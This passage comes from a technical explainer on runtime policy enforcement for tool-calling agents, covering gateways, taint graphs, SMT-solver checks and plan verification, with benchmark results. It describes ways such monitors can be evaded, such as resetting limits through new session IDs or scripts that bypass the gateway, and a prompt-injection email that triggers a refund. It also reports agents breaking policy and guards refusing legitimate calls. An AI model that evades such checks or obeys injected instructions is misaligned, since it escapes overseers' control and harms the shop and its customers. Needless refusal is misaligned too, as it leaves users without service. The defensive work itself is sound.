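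The gateway refuses any call that no `permit` covers, so if a shop wrote only R1 to R6 as six `forbid` rules, its agent could not call any tool. The shop also has to permit each tool, including the identity check. If the gateway refuses the identity check, the history never contains a successful one, and R1 blocks every account action. AgentCore has a logging mode that records what a new policy would have decided without enforcing it, which is a good way to find such mistakes.

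In early September 2026, AWS's documentation listed limits of 25 temporal policies per policy engine, three temporal operators per policy and 24 hours per window. R4 is satisfied by a check of one kind (knowledge, possession or inherence) from the last 15 minutes together with a check of a different kind from the last 10. Listing the six possible combinations in one policy takes twelve operators, four times the limit. Giving each combination its own `forbid` doesn't work, because any one `forbid` can block the call, so the customer would have to satisfy all six combinations.

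Four `forbid` rules are enough, provided that the gateway accepts "or" between temporal conditions. One rule requires a successful check of any kind in the last 10 minutes. The other three each cover one pair of kinds and require at least one of the two to have passed in the last 15 minutes. If two kinds were missing, the rule for that pair would block the call, so at least two kinds must have passed within 15 minutes. At least one of them is therefore different from the kind that satisfied the 10-minute rule. No rule needs more than three operators. If the authentication tool returns the kinds only after both have passed, as suggested earlier, one operator is enough.

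According to the documentation, the gateway never generates a session ID, and a call without one fails if the engine contains a temporal policy. This is safer than giving each such call a new ID, which would start it with an empty history.

### Starting a new session

R1 and R2 require an earlier event, so if a new session starts with an empty history, the gateway refuses the call until the customer passes another check or a supervisor approves again. This is inconvenient but safe. A rule that limits the number of earlier events is unsafe in a new session, because the gateway has no events to count and can allow a call that exceeds the limit.

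The rule that requires approval once refunds on an account exceed $500 in 24 hours can miss refunds made in separate chats. Each chat has its own session, so a customer who receives $490 in each of ten chats gets $4,900 without approval. The earlier protection against stolen accounts has the same weakness. It prohibits relying on a phone number that changed in the past day, written ¬O≤24h phone_changed(a). A thief can change the number in one chat and then open another, whose history doesn't include the change, so the condition is true.

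AWS acknowledges that its rate limits apply within one session and that the caller supplies the session ID. The shop's application should choose the ID, because an agent that could choose it could reset its limits by changing it. Deriving the ID from the customer's account number would let successive chats share a history. But the gateway also separates histories by caller, so refunds made through a member of staff would still be counted separately. The refund system's database is a better place for limits that have to cover every chat.

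Changing the rules has a similar effect. When a shop adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore ends the engine's active temporal sessions, and the next request in each session fails. The application then has to start a new session with an empty history. If the shop tightens a refund rule at noon, customers who reached their limit that morning can start again with a refund count of zero.

### When several agents share the work

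A chronological list of events is less useful when several agents work at once, because it doesn't show which events influenced which. Suppose one agent reads the shop's email and another issues refunds. At 11:00 the first agent reads a stranger's message containing a hidden instruction to refund C91, and passes the request on. At 11:02 the second agent requests a $40 refund on C91. It also requests a $40 refund on C88, in a separate conversation with a real customer. Both requests come after the email, but the email influenced only the request for C91.

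Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, record such influences in a graph. Their system, FORGE, was called PCAS in an earlier version. It links each message to everything in the prompt that produced it, and each tool result to the call that requested it. Policies are in Datalog, a database language whose rules can refer to themselves. The first two rules below come from their paper, with a variable renamed, and the third adapts theirs to the shop:

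```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Tainted(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, however many messages lie between them. The gateway therefore refuses the refund on C91 unless it has an approval. The rule doesn't affect the refund on C88.

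The graph also shows which agent an approval was for. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a medical research system with five agents, which needed a supervisor's approval before querying a drug database. An approval covered only the agent run that obtained it, so each new run had to ask again. The agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. All 15 final answers were correct in both cases. The average time per trial rose from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE.

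The links show only what *may* have influenced an event. A model that has read a malicious email might ignore it, but everything the model writes afterwards is still linked to that email. Blocking actions because of these links can therefore stop legitimate work. In a test with hidden instructions in tool results, adding FORGE to a simpler defence cut the attacks' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy reduced the completion rate to 33.2%.

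### What the agent does after a refusal

When FORGE refuses a tool call, it gives the agent an explanation so that the agent can try another way to help the customer. Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, with the written policy in the prompt in every run. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, although Gemini's results fell slightly on both. The airline gains were concentrated in tasks where FORGE had refused something, which suggests that the agents could use the explanations. With 32 agents running simultaneously, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor.

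Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses to a forbidden call. In "block-and-warn", the gateway refuses the call with a warning but allows it if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. In "soft-block", it ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The scores below are the average share of rules that each model followed, weighted by importance:

| Model | No intervention | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
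|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings raised compliance in five of the seven models. Ending the run scored lower than warnings for every model except Qwen3.5-397B, and lower than doing nothing for three models.

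For R2, the gateway should send the warning and also refuse every repeated refund call until a supervisor approves. The results of this test don't justify letting the agent repeat a forbidden refund. Many of the test's rules required the agent to complete a sequence of steps, so ending the run early lowered the score even if the agent had done nothing harmful. The tools performed made-up arithmetic, so a forbidden call harmed no one.

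Elkoussy and Perez also point out that stopping a task halfway can itself do damage. Suppose an exchange requires cancelling one order and placing another. If the gateway allows the cancellation but refuses the new order, the customer ends up with neither item. The shop could combine the two calls into one tool, so that the gateway decides on the whole exchange before anything changes.

### Acting before a violation

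The gateway can also try to prevent the refusal. Suppose a customer's identity check is 14 minutes old and the agent is about to look up her order before requesting a refund. By the time the agent requests the refund, the check will have expired. A monitor that predicted the expiry could prompt the agent to repeat the check first.

Alamdari and colleagues built a system of this kind, TRAC. After each event it rewrites every rule into a formula for what must still happen or must not happen. It then samples several possible continuations from the agent's model, up to three steps ahead, and estimates the probability of a violation from how many of them break a rule. If the probability is too high, TRAC uses one of three interventions:

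- It samples five outputs and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the threatened rule to the prompt, in ordinary language.
- It takes the next output from a model whose prompt tells it only to follow the rules and leaves out the task.

The tests of TRAC used three simulated worlds, where agents planned truck deliveries, cooked meals and did simple science experiments. Each setting had 40 runs. For every combination of model and world, at least one intervention reduced violations, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. A customer-service agent's next three steps depend on what the customer types, which is probably harder to predict than a simulated kitchen. Sampling continuations also requires extra calls to the model, whereas a gateway can check R1 by looking up one row.

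Reducing violations doesn't eliminate them, so the shop still needs the ordinary check at the gateway. TRAC also relies on a component that decides which events have occurred, and the proof that TRAC's verdicts are correct assumes this component makes no mistakes.

### What the shop has to trust

Palumbo and colleagues state two conditions for FORGE's guarantee. Every relevant action must pass through the monitor before it takes effect, and the monitor's information must be accurate. Any gateway needs both. InfoQ lists more specific requirements from the Dogwood project, including trusted time stamps, authenticated events and durable storage. For the shop, they come to this:

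| What the shop relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Every refund passes through the gateway | The agent runs a script that contacts the card company directly |
| Time stamps are correct | The identity service's clock is three minutes fast, so a check that is 17 minutes old appears to be 14 minutes old |
| Identities are genuine | Somebody uses Mara's password |
| The log is complete and nobody can alter it | The gateway restarts and loses the morning's refunds |
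| Names stay the same | A developer renames the refund tool, and a spending limit stops counting its calls |
| Customers' histories stay separate | One customer's approval appears in another's history |

The first condition is easier to meet if the agent never has the password or key for the card company's system. FORGE can add a credential to a web request after approving it, so a script that bypasses the monitor has no valid credential. But FORGE doesn't cover network connections outside the software libraries it monitors. Similarly, if calls pass through other companies' software on the way, that software has to forward an identity token, or AgentCore's temporal policies don't apply.

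The gateway can time-stamp every event itself to avoid clock differences. AgentCore's tracing data includes the exact time it used for each request, so an auditor can repeat the calculation.

A restart is most dangerous for limits, for the same reason a new session is. If the gateway restarts with empty tables, customers and supervisors have to repeat themselves under R1 and R2, but every spending total returns to zero. The gateway should therefore save each event before releasing the call, and after a restart it should refuse refunds until it has rebuilt its tables.

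## Using a constraint solver to check and steer tool calls

A monitor evaluates a formula whose values it already has. An *SMT solver* can also handle a formula with unknowns, which may be numbers, strings or other data. It decides whether some choice of values for the unknowns makes the formula true. If so, the formula is *satisfiable*, and otherwise it is *unsatisfiable*. Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, uses the SMT solver Z3 to decide whether an agent may make a tool call.

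### From a tool call to a formula

Agent-C joins the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call with "and" to make one formula. The trace fixes the earlier positions in the run, the proposed call fixes the next one, and all later positions are unknown. If the formula is satisfiable, the run can still continue in some way that follows the rules, so the call may go ahead. If it is unsatisfiable, the call breaks a rule whatever happens next. Requiring *every* continuation to follow the rules would block every call, because an agent can always break a rule later.

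The refund-destination rule shows how this works. In the PayPal case from Kamath and colleagues, the customer, Mia Garcia, wants to return everything in order #W5490111, with the refund going to paypal_9497703 instead of her credit card. Suppose the agent has looked up her account and the order, at positions 0 and 1, and proposes the return at position 2. Write Tₜ for the tool at position t, and let sameₜ be true if the refund would go to the original payment method. The rule is

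∀t (Tₜ = return → (sameₜ or contains(paymentₜ, "gift_card")))

Agent-C reads the order record to find the value of same₂, and the proposed call then adds

T₂ = return and order₂ = "#W5490111" and payment₂ = "paypal_9497703" and same₂ = false

The rule must hold at t = 2, but at that point its left side is true and both halves of its right side are false, and no later event can change that.

| Refund destination | same₂ | Contains "gift_card" | Whole formula | Verdict |
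|---|---|---|---|---|
| paypal_9497703 | False | False | Unsatisfiable | Refused |
| The original credit card | True | False | Satisfiable | Allowed |
| A gift card | False | True | Satisfiable | Allowed |

This example didn't really need a solver. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes another solver-based monitor, points out that a safety rule on a finite recorded trace expands into a formula without "for all" or "there is". If every value in that formula is known, an ordinary program can evaluate it. The same applies to R1 to R6, which depend only on past events.

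A solver becomes useful when a rule concerns future actions. In the exchange where the agent has to cancel one order and place another, suppose one rule requires a new order after every such cancellation, and a second forbids new orders on an account after the agent has flagged it for review. The agent has flagged account A17 and now proposes the cancellation. A monitor that checks only past conditions would allow it, since neither rule requires anything to happen before a cancellation. The solver finds no acceptable continuation, because placing a new order breaks the second rule and not placing one breaks the first. Agent-C would refuse the cancellation, and the customer would keep her original order.

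The solver only establishes that the rules allow at least one way to continue. The formula doesn't include whether the replacement is in stock, so the cancellation passes even if it is out of stock.

### Agent-C's rule language

Developers write Agent-C's rules with five predicates, which they can combine with "and", "or" and "not". In these predicates, P and Q are tools, and φ and ψ are conditions on their calls. In the last three predicates, ψ can also compare the two calls.

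| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | Every call to P satisfies φ |
| Exists(P, φ) | Some call to P satisfies φ |
| Before(P, φ, Q, ψ) | Every call to P that satisfies φ comes after a call to Q that satisfies ψ |
| After(P, φ, Q, ψ) | Every call to P that satisfies φ comes before a call to Q that satisfies ψ |
| Seq(P, φ, Q, ψ) | A call to P that satisfies φ occurs, and then a call to Q that satisfies ψ |

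Without its 30-minute window, R2 would be

```
before(
  issue_refund(charge=c, amount=m), m > 500,
  f:request_approval(charge=d), d == c && output(f) == "approved"
)
```

Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, in which positions in the trace are ordinary variables:

∀t (Tₜ = issue_refund and mₜ > 500 → ∃u (u < t and Tᵤ = request_approval and cᵤ = cₜ and outputᵤ = "approved"))

This is the "once" operator with the positions written out. The window is missing because the trace doesn't record times. The language also lacks "since" because each predicate relates at most two events, so it can't express the condition that no refund has completed between an approval and the present request. For either condition, the shop would need a state function, such as one that returns the age of the latest unused approval.

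Combining predicates can also forbid more than the developer intended. Suppose a shop wants an identity check, then an approval, then a refund, and writes this as two "Before" rules. The second rule requires an identity check before every approval, including approvals that never lead to a refund.

### Making the model write another call

A gateway returns an error when it refuses a call. Agent-C can discard the call and have the model write a different one. A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, other software can read these probabilities and remove tokens that the model has just written. Agent-C uses this as follows:

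1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If one has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C removes only that argument.
3. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads the relevant records and runs the solver.
4. If the formula is satisfiable, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C removes the whole call, and the model writes another, with a penalty for repeating the first.
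5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message with possible reasons to the prompt.

In the algorithm by Kamath and colleagues, the solver runs only once a tool call has all its arguments. It therefore detects a forbidden refund no earlier than a gateway would, although they describe the method as detecting violations while the model is generating tokens.

In one test, a customer asked to exchange two tea kettles. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, tried to read his order before checking who he was. Agent-C rejected the call, and the model then looked him up by name and postal code and completed the exchange. With DynaGuard in place of Agent-C, the agent read the order without an identity check and told him what was in it.

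Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all the token probabilities, so Agent-C has to discard rejected output entirely and send the full prompt again. Kamath and colleagues compared this method with backtracking on Qwen3-8B, which can run either way. Conformance was 100% with both. The model completed 42.1% of ordinary retail tasks with backtracking and 36.5% with repeated prompts. Backtracking wasted an average of 18 tokens on rejected output, compared with 257 for repeated prompts.

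The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so resending the prompt probably achieved little until the error message changed the prompt.

### What the soundness theorem assumes

The theorem is that if the trace complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace with that call added also complies. This holds because Agent-C returns a call only after the solver has reported "satisfiable", except for its own error-reporting call, which no rule mentions. Adding the tool's output to the trace afterwards can't break a rule, because rules may refer only to the outputs of earlier calls. By induction, every run that ends normally complies.

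The theorem assumes that Z3 is right when it reports "satisfiable", that the functions that read the records return correct values, and that the formulas express the policy correctly. It doesn't assume that Z3 always reaches an answer. A solver could run forever on some formulas of this kind, so Agent-C stops Z3 after two minutes and allows a call only if the result is "satisfiable". A timeout therefore can't let a forbidden refund through, though it can block a legitimate one.

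The words "ends normally" exclude some runs. Suppose the shop requires a confirmation email after every change of payout account, and the model stops without sending one. Agent-C marks the run as ended in error, but the email is still unsent.

The theorem also assumes that the events recorded in the trace really happened. Kamath and colleagues made τ-bench's rule about customer confirmation checkable by adding a tool named `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record the customer's agreement. Like the shop's `record_consent` tool, it relies on the agent's own report.

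### The experiment on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues ran all 165 τ-bench tasks and wrote 34 adversarial ones, 17 for each domain. In these, the simulated customer wants something the policy forbids, such as returning somebody else's order or cancelling an order that has already arrived. They repeated the runs three times and compared Agent-C with three alternatives:

- no guard, with the policy only in the prompt
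- AgentSpec, with the same policies rewritten in its own rule language
- DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model, with the policy in English.

*Conformance* is the share of runs that follow the policy. *Utility*, their measure of task success, is the share of ordinary runs that follow the policy and also complete the task. *Harm* is the share of adversarial runs in which the agent breaks the policy and does what the malicious customer wants. The retail results for Qwen3-32B, the largest open-weight model in the test, were:

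| Guard | Conformance, ordinary tasks | Task success | Conformance, adversarial tasks | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 66.7% | 19.6% |
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 70.6% | 13.7% |

DynaGuard let some violations through and still made the agent less useful than it was with no guard. It rejected many calls in the tea-kettle run, which may explain much of the low score. AgentSpec's rules couldn't refer to the shop's records. In one run, the agent correctly identified a customer as Sophia Hernandez and then tried to open an order belonging to Ethan Thomas. However, Agent-C's developers wrote the AgentSpec rules, so the comparison depends partly on the quality of those rules. AgentSpec also did slightly better on one measure, completing 38.7% of the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, compared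 with 35.8% for Agent-C.

For the two closed models, conformance with Agent-C was 100% and harm was 0% throughout. The other results were:

| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C, ordinary tasks | Task success without Agent-C | Task success with Agent-C | Harm without Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 11.8% |
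| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 2.0% |

The overall conformance rates, which rose from 77.4% to 100% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, combine ordinary and adversarial tasks. With ordinary retail customers, both models already complied more than 90% of the time. Sonnet's 29.4% harm rate is five tasks out of 17, so a single task would change it by about six percentage points.

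Across both domains, task success rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, according to the conference abstract by Kamath and colleagues. The full paper's abstract has higher figures, but its tables match the conference abstract. Sonnet's 1.5-point gain in the airline domain is about as large as the variation between trials. The closed-model tests didn't include AgentSpec or DynaGuard, so it is unclear whether a simpler guard would have done as well there.

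With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average to complete an ordinary task, compared with 333 seconds without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard.

### Conformance by construction

Agent-C's 100% conformance score follows almost entirely from its design. Conformance means following the specified policies, and Agent-C refused every call that broke its formulas for those policies. A lower score would have meant a bug in the software or a disagreement between the formulas and the scoring. The 0% harm rate also follows from the design, because a run counts as harmful only if it breaks the policy.

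The result therefore shows that the software works as the theorem says, but it provides little evidence that the formulas capture the policy. For example, the refund rule still lets through gift cards that belong to other people, without lowering the score. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, rather than the researchers, wrote the retail formulas, conformance was again 100%.

The experiment says more about how often unguarded models break the rules and whether enforcement stops them from finishing their work.

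### Why the agents completed more tasks

Task success rose for both closed models despite the refused calls, partly because a completed task counts only if the agent followed the policy. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) measured task completion and policy compliance separately. In its system, the agent writes a plan, and a monitor can also check each call. With a plan but no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the airline tasks in τ²-bench, but only 38% without a violation. With the monitor, it still completed 62%, all without violations. The monitor therefore raised the reported success rate by 24 points without raising the share of tasks completed. Since refusals didn't reduce that share, the agent must often have found a permitted way to reach the same result.

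Refusing a forbidden call can also keep a task from failing. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this on a corrected version of the τ²-bench airline tasks. Many of the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request. If the agent cancels a flight that policy doesn't allow it to cancel, the tool reports success and the final database is wrong. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

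Reddy and colleagues used four short programs, rather than a solver, to check tool calls before they ran. Each program checked one rule against the database. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check refused a call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which may be due to chance. A larger repetition of the experiment gave nearly the same overall gain.

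The retail tools already return errors for many forbidden calls, so added checks have less damage to prevent. In a small test on eight retail tasks, adding checks lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because a bug blocked valid second attempts. Agent-C's retail gains for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 therefore probably come more from the definition of success than from preventing damage. An agent that reads an order before checking the customer's identity breaks the policy without damaging the database. Agent-C makes the agent check identity first, so the run counts as a success.

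Refusing a call helps only if the rule behind the refusal is correct. Reddy and colleagues compared each refused call with the benchmark's correct solution. The cancellation check refused 161 calls, none of which were in the correct solution. The baggage check refused 42 calls, 40 of which were in the correct solution. Because the checks are deterministic, the baggage check makes the same mistake every time.

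### When a language model supplies the facts

The results are weaker when the solver depends on a language model for its facts. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) encodes the airline's rules in SMT-LIB, a standard text format for solver input. For each tool, an expert lists the facts needed to check its rules. When the agent proposes a call, GPT-4o extracts those facts from the conversation and the call's arguments, and Z3 checks them against the rules. If they conflict, the agent receives a minimal set of conflicting conditions as an explanation and can revise its plan up to three times.

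They ran the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench four times each, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer. With the checker, 29% of the calls that change the database were invalid, compared with about half without it. The agent also made slightly fewer correct changes, so the checker seems to have blocked or discouraged some valid ones. Task success was slightly higher and more consistent. With the checker, the rate of solving a task in all four attempts was 26% below the single-attempt rate, compared with 40% below without it.

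So many invalid calls may have remained for several reasons. Winston and colleagues appear to count a call as valid only if the benchmark expects it, so booking the wrong flight would be invalid even if it broke no rule. GPT-4o may also extract the wrong facts. If a customer says that she booked this morning, it may extract that as the booking time, although the record says last week. Reddy and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs with checks that read the database, and in at most one of 16 without them.

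A missing fact causes a different error. Suppose the airline permits a cancellation exactly when the customer booked no more than 24 hours ago, and GPT-4o can't find the booking time. The number of hours, h, is then an unknown. Winston and colleagues ask the solver whether the call can be permitted, and the answer is yes, because h could be 3. The safer question is whether the call can be *forbidden*:

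| Booking age | Can the call be permitted? | Can the call be forbidden? |
|---|---|---|
| h = 3 | Yes | No |
| h = 30 | No | Yes |
| h unknown | Yes | Yes |

A gateway should allow the cancellation only if the value in the last column is "No". The two questions are equivalent when every fact is known, so the problem is easy to overlook in tests with complete records.

The other remedy is to remove the language model from the check. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) uses facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the agent's own claims, and decides within microseconds. A shop would still have to take the booking time from a tool result, since customers can lie.

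### Proving a plan before the first call

Agent-C steers the agent one call at a time. The system by He and colleagues has the agent first write its whole plan as a small program with branches. In their example, the plan for a cancellation looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was within 24 hours. Dafny, a program verifier that relies on an SMT solver, then tries to prove that every path through the plan follows the rules. Dafny rejects this plan before any tool runs because it never checks whether the customer has already flown part of the trip, and the agent gets a specific error to fix.

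Proving a long plan is difficult, so GPT-5.4-mini used a prepared library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds, and wrote only the part that joins them. With the library, 65 of its 68 airline plans passed within the allowed number of retries, compared with 38 of 60 without it. The agent can still depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks each tool call.

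Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most from the full system. It completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, up from 52.0% with no guard, and 90.4% of the retail tasks, up from 46.5%. The cost per airline task rose from $0.32 to $0.80 because the agent writes a new plan at each turn. Conformance was 100%, again by construction. He et al. corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the first versions did not fully match the policy.

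### Faulty tasks in the benchmark

The airline results depend on a flawed set of tasks. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of its agent leaderboard, lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known issues. The university's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* removes those tasks and gives the reasons. Some descriptions are ambiguous, some tasks ask for changes on dates that have passed, and some answer keys contain mistakes or contradict the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbids it.

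No agent can both follow the policy and match an answer key that breaks it. Tasks with such keys lower the highest score Agent-C could reach, and they may partly explain why raising Sonnet's airline conformance by 30 points raised its task success by only 1.5 points. The best accuracy on Princeton University's leaderboard is 58.8% for all 50 tasks and 83.1% for the 26 left after removing the flawed ones. The flaws should affect conformance less, since it depends on the rules and not on the answer keys.

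### Violation rates of newer models

The models in these experiments are no longer current. He and colleagues tested two models from 2026, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, along with two from late 2025. They also reran AgentSpec on all four. The table gives the share of τ²-bench tasks in which the agent broke at least one rule:

| Model | Airline, no guard | Airline, AgentSpec | Retail, no guard | Retail, AgentSpec |
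|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.0% | 14.0% | 12.3% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.0% | 24.0% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.0% | 38.0% | 11.4% | 8.8% |

AgentSpec helped on the airline tasks, particularly with GPT-5.4-mini, but made little difference in retail. Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 18% of airline tasks and 12.3% of retail tasks, while Sonnet 4.5 had done so in 30% and 7.0% in the Agent-C experiment. The two experiments used different formulas and versions of the benchmark, so these rates don't establish whether newer models comply more often. He and colleagues also ran the models at low reasoning effort where they had that setting, which may have increased the number of violations.

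Reddy and colleagues also tried their four checks on GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-5. The checks blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs, and task success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They didn't repeat this test, and the 95% interval for the gain is wide, from 0.4 to 20.8 points. None of these experiments includes the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since then.

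## Checking the rule set before deployment

A gateway enforces whatever rules it receives, even if one rule never applies or the rules together block every refund. A shop can find many such mistakes by analysing the rules before any customer talks to the agent.

### Assuming the agent may attempt anything

The earlier proof about R2 covered every possible execution without describing the language model. Describing it would be difficult because, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes, its random output breaks the assumptions behind classical verification.

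The shop can check other properties in the same way. It describes only the gateway and the tools, and assumes that the agent may attempt any call, with any arguments, in any order. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* likewise recommends treating the model as untrusted.

*Tether* (2026) states the goal as a theorem. Let S₀ be the starting state, ā any finite sequence of attempted calls, and exec(S₀, ā) the state that results when the policy governs those calls. The policy is safe from a bad condition ψ if

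∀ā ¬ψ(exec(S₀, ā))

A language model tries to prove this by induction on the sequence, or proposes a counterexample. It writes the proof in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. Someone still has to test any proposed counterexample against the policy.

*Tether* checks whether secret data can reach the agent, but the same method can check the shop's rules. For example, R1, R4 and R5 allow a payout account to change because of a code sent to a phone number less than 24 hours old. The counterexample is the earlier theft in which the thief changed the phone number first. With the 24-hour wait suggested there, no sequence of actions allows this, provided that the history contains every change of number.

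Such a proof depends on an accurate description of the tools. Many of the airline tools that Reddy and colleagues studied don't enforce the policy, so a verifier that assumed they did would prove claims that don't hold. The proof also assumes that the gateway's program evaluates the formulas correctly. *LEANGUARD* (2026) removes that assumption for its own checker by proving that the checker agrees with a separate definition of the temporal rules. After refusing a call, LEANGUARD can also search for a similar call and prove that the rules allow it. The customer may not want the new call, so R5 is still needed.

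### Dead ends, vacuous rules and conflicts

Suppose the shop adds two rules about looking up customers:

- The agent may look up a customer's record only after an identity check for that account.
- The agent may run an identity check only after looking up the record, because the record contains the security question.

Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they form a *dead end*. Neither action can come first, so no identity check can succeed and R1 blocks every account action.

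*NOMOS* reports an example from τ-bench's retail policy, which requires the agent to authenticate customers first. An automatic translation turned this requirement into a draft rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. Because the rule also blocked the only two tools that can authenticate a customer, the agent could never call any tool. The error was caught by comparing the tools that the rule blocks with the tools that could satisfy its condition, a check that doesn't need a solver.

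That test examines one rule at a time, so it would miss two rules that block each other. To find those, the shop can list the tools that have no prerequisites, add every tool whose prerequisites are all on the list, and repeat until nothing changes. Any tool not on the final list can never run. In the example, the list leaves out the lookup, the identity check and every refund.

Two sample policies from AWS would block both transfers and balance lookups if a developer combined only their time-based rules. One rule permits a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. The other permits a balance lookup only if a transfer completed within the past five minutes, so neither could happen first. AWS's transfer sample also includes a rule that always permits lookups. Including that rule would fix the problem, but the five-minute condition would then have no effect.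 AWS doesn't suggest combining the samples, but developers do copy from documentation.

A *vacuous* rule has a condition that never arises, so it holds on every trace without restricting anything. Suppose the shop forbids payout changes for 24 hours after the agent flags an account for fraud, and the rule is triggered by a response event from `flag_account`. If nobody has written a permit for that tool, the gateway refuses the agent's attempt to flag an account and records an error event. As AWS explains, a condition on responses never matches an error event, so a thief's payout change goes through. Somebody would notice a missing permit for the identity check within the hour, because it would block every customer, but nobody would notice this one. The shop can find vacuous rules by checking, for each rule, whether any trace that the gateway allows makes its condition true.

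In a *conflict*, a prohibition cancels a permission. In an example from AWS, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. The `forbid` rule overrides the permission, so gold customers get no refunds. The author probably meant to forbid refunds *above* $500.

Rules can overlap on purpose. Another pair of rules in the same post permits refunds below $500 and forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. Both apply to a $50 refund on an old order, and the shop wants to refuse it. AWS therefore looks for a prohibition that covers everything a permission allows. *VEPA* (2026) is stricter and rejects a rule set if two rules with opposite decisions can apply to the same event. Its rules then need no order of precedence, but the shop would also have to add the 90-day limit to the permission.

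### Whether a legitimate refund can still be completed

A set of rules is consistent if at least one trace satisfies all of them. This is a very weak requirement, because an agent that makes no calls satisfies R1 to R6 and even the two lookup rules that block each other.

The shop should ask, for each job it wants done, whether some trace completes the job and follows every rule. For a refund on charge c, the formula to test is

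R1 and R2 and R3 and R4 and R5 and R6 and F refunded(c)

Unlike the safety proof, which assumed the worst about the agent, this test assumes that the agent makes sensible calls, the customer answers and the supervisors approve. If no refund can go through even then, the fault is in the rules.

Time limits can cause dead ends that a list of prerequisites doesn't reveal. Suppose the shop allows only one identity check per chat and requires it before the agent asks for approval. If supervisors take at least 20 minutes to answer, the identity check is more than 15 minutes old by the time an approval arrives, so R1 blocks the refund. Starting a new chat doesn't help, because its history doesn't contain the approval.

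A wrong step can make an otherwise achievable job impossible to finish. When He and colleagues verify an agent's plan, they check separately from policy compliance that the plan cannot get stuck at any intermediate state. This requirement would be too strong for the shop if it applied to every situation an agent could reach, because R6 is supposed to make an address change impossible once the order has shipped.

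### Dual approval as a staffing question

A shop's staffing can make R3 impossible to satisfy. Wang and Li (2007) study this as the *workflow satisfiability problem* in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*. A workflow has steps, a list of people who may perform each step, and constraints such as "different people must perform these two steps". The problem is to decide whether there is a way to assign permitted people to the steps that satisfies all the constraints.

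Suppose three people are on shift: the supervisors Mara and Tomas, and Priya from the warehouse. A staff member asks the agent to refund $6,000 for a returned item. The stricter version of R3 requires the requester and both approvers to be different people.

| Step | Who may perform it |
|---|---|
| Confirm the return | Priya |
| Request the refund | Mara or Tomas |
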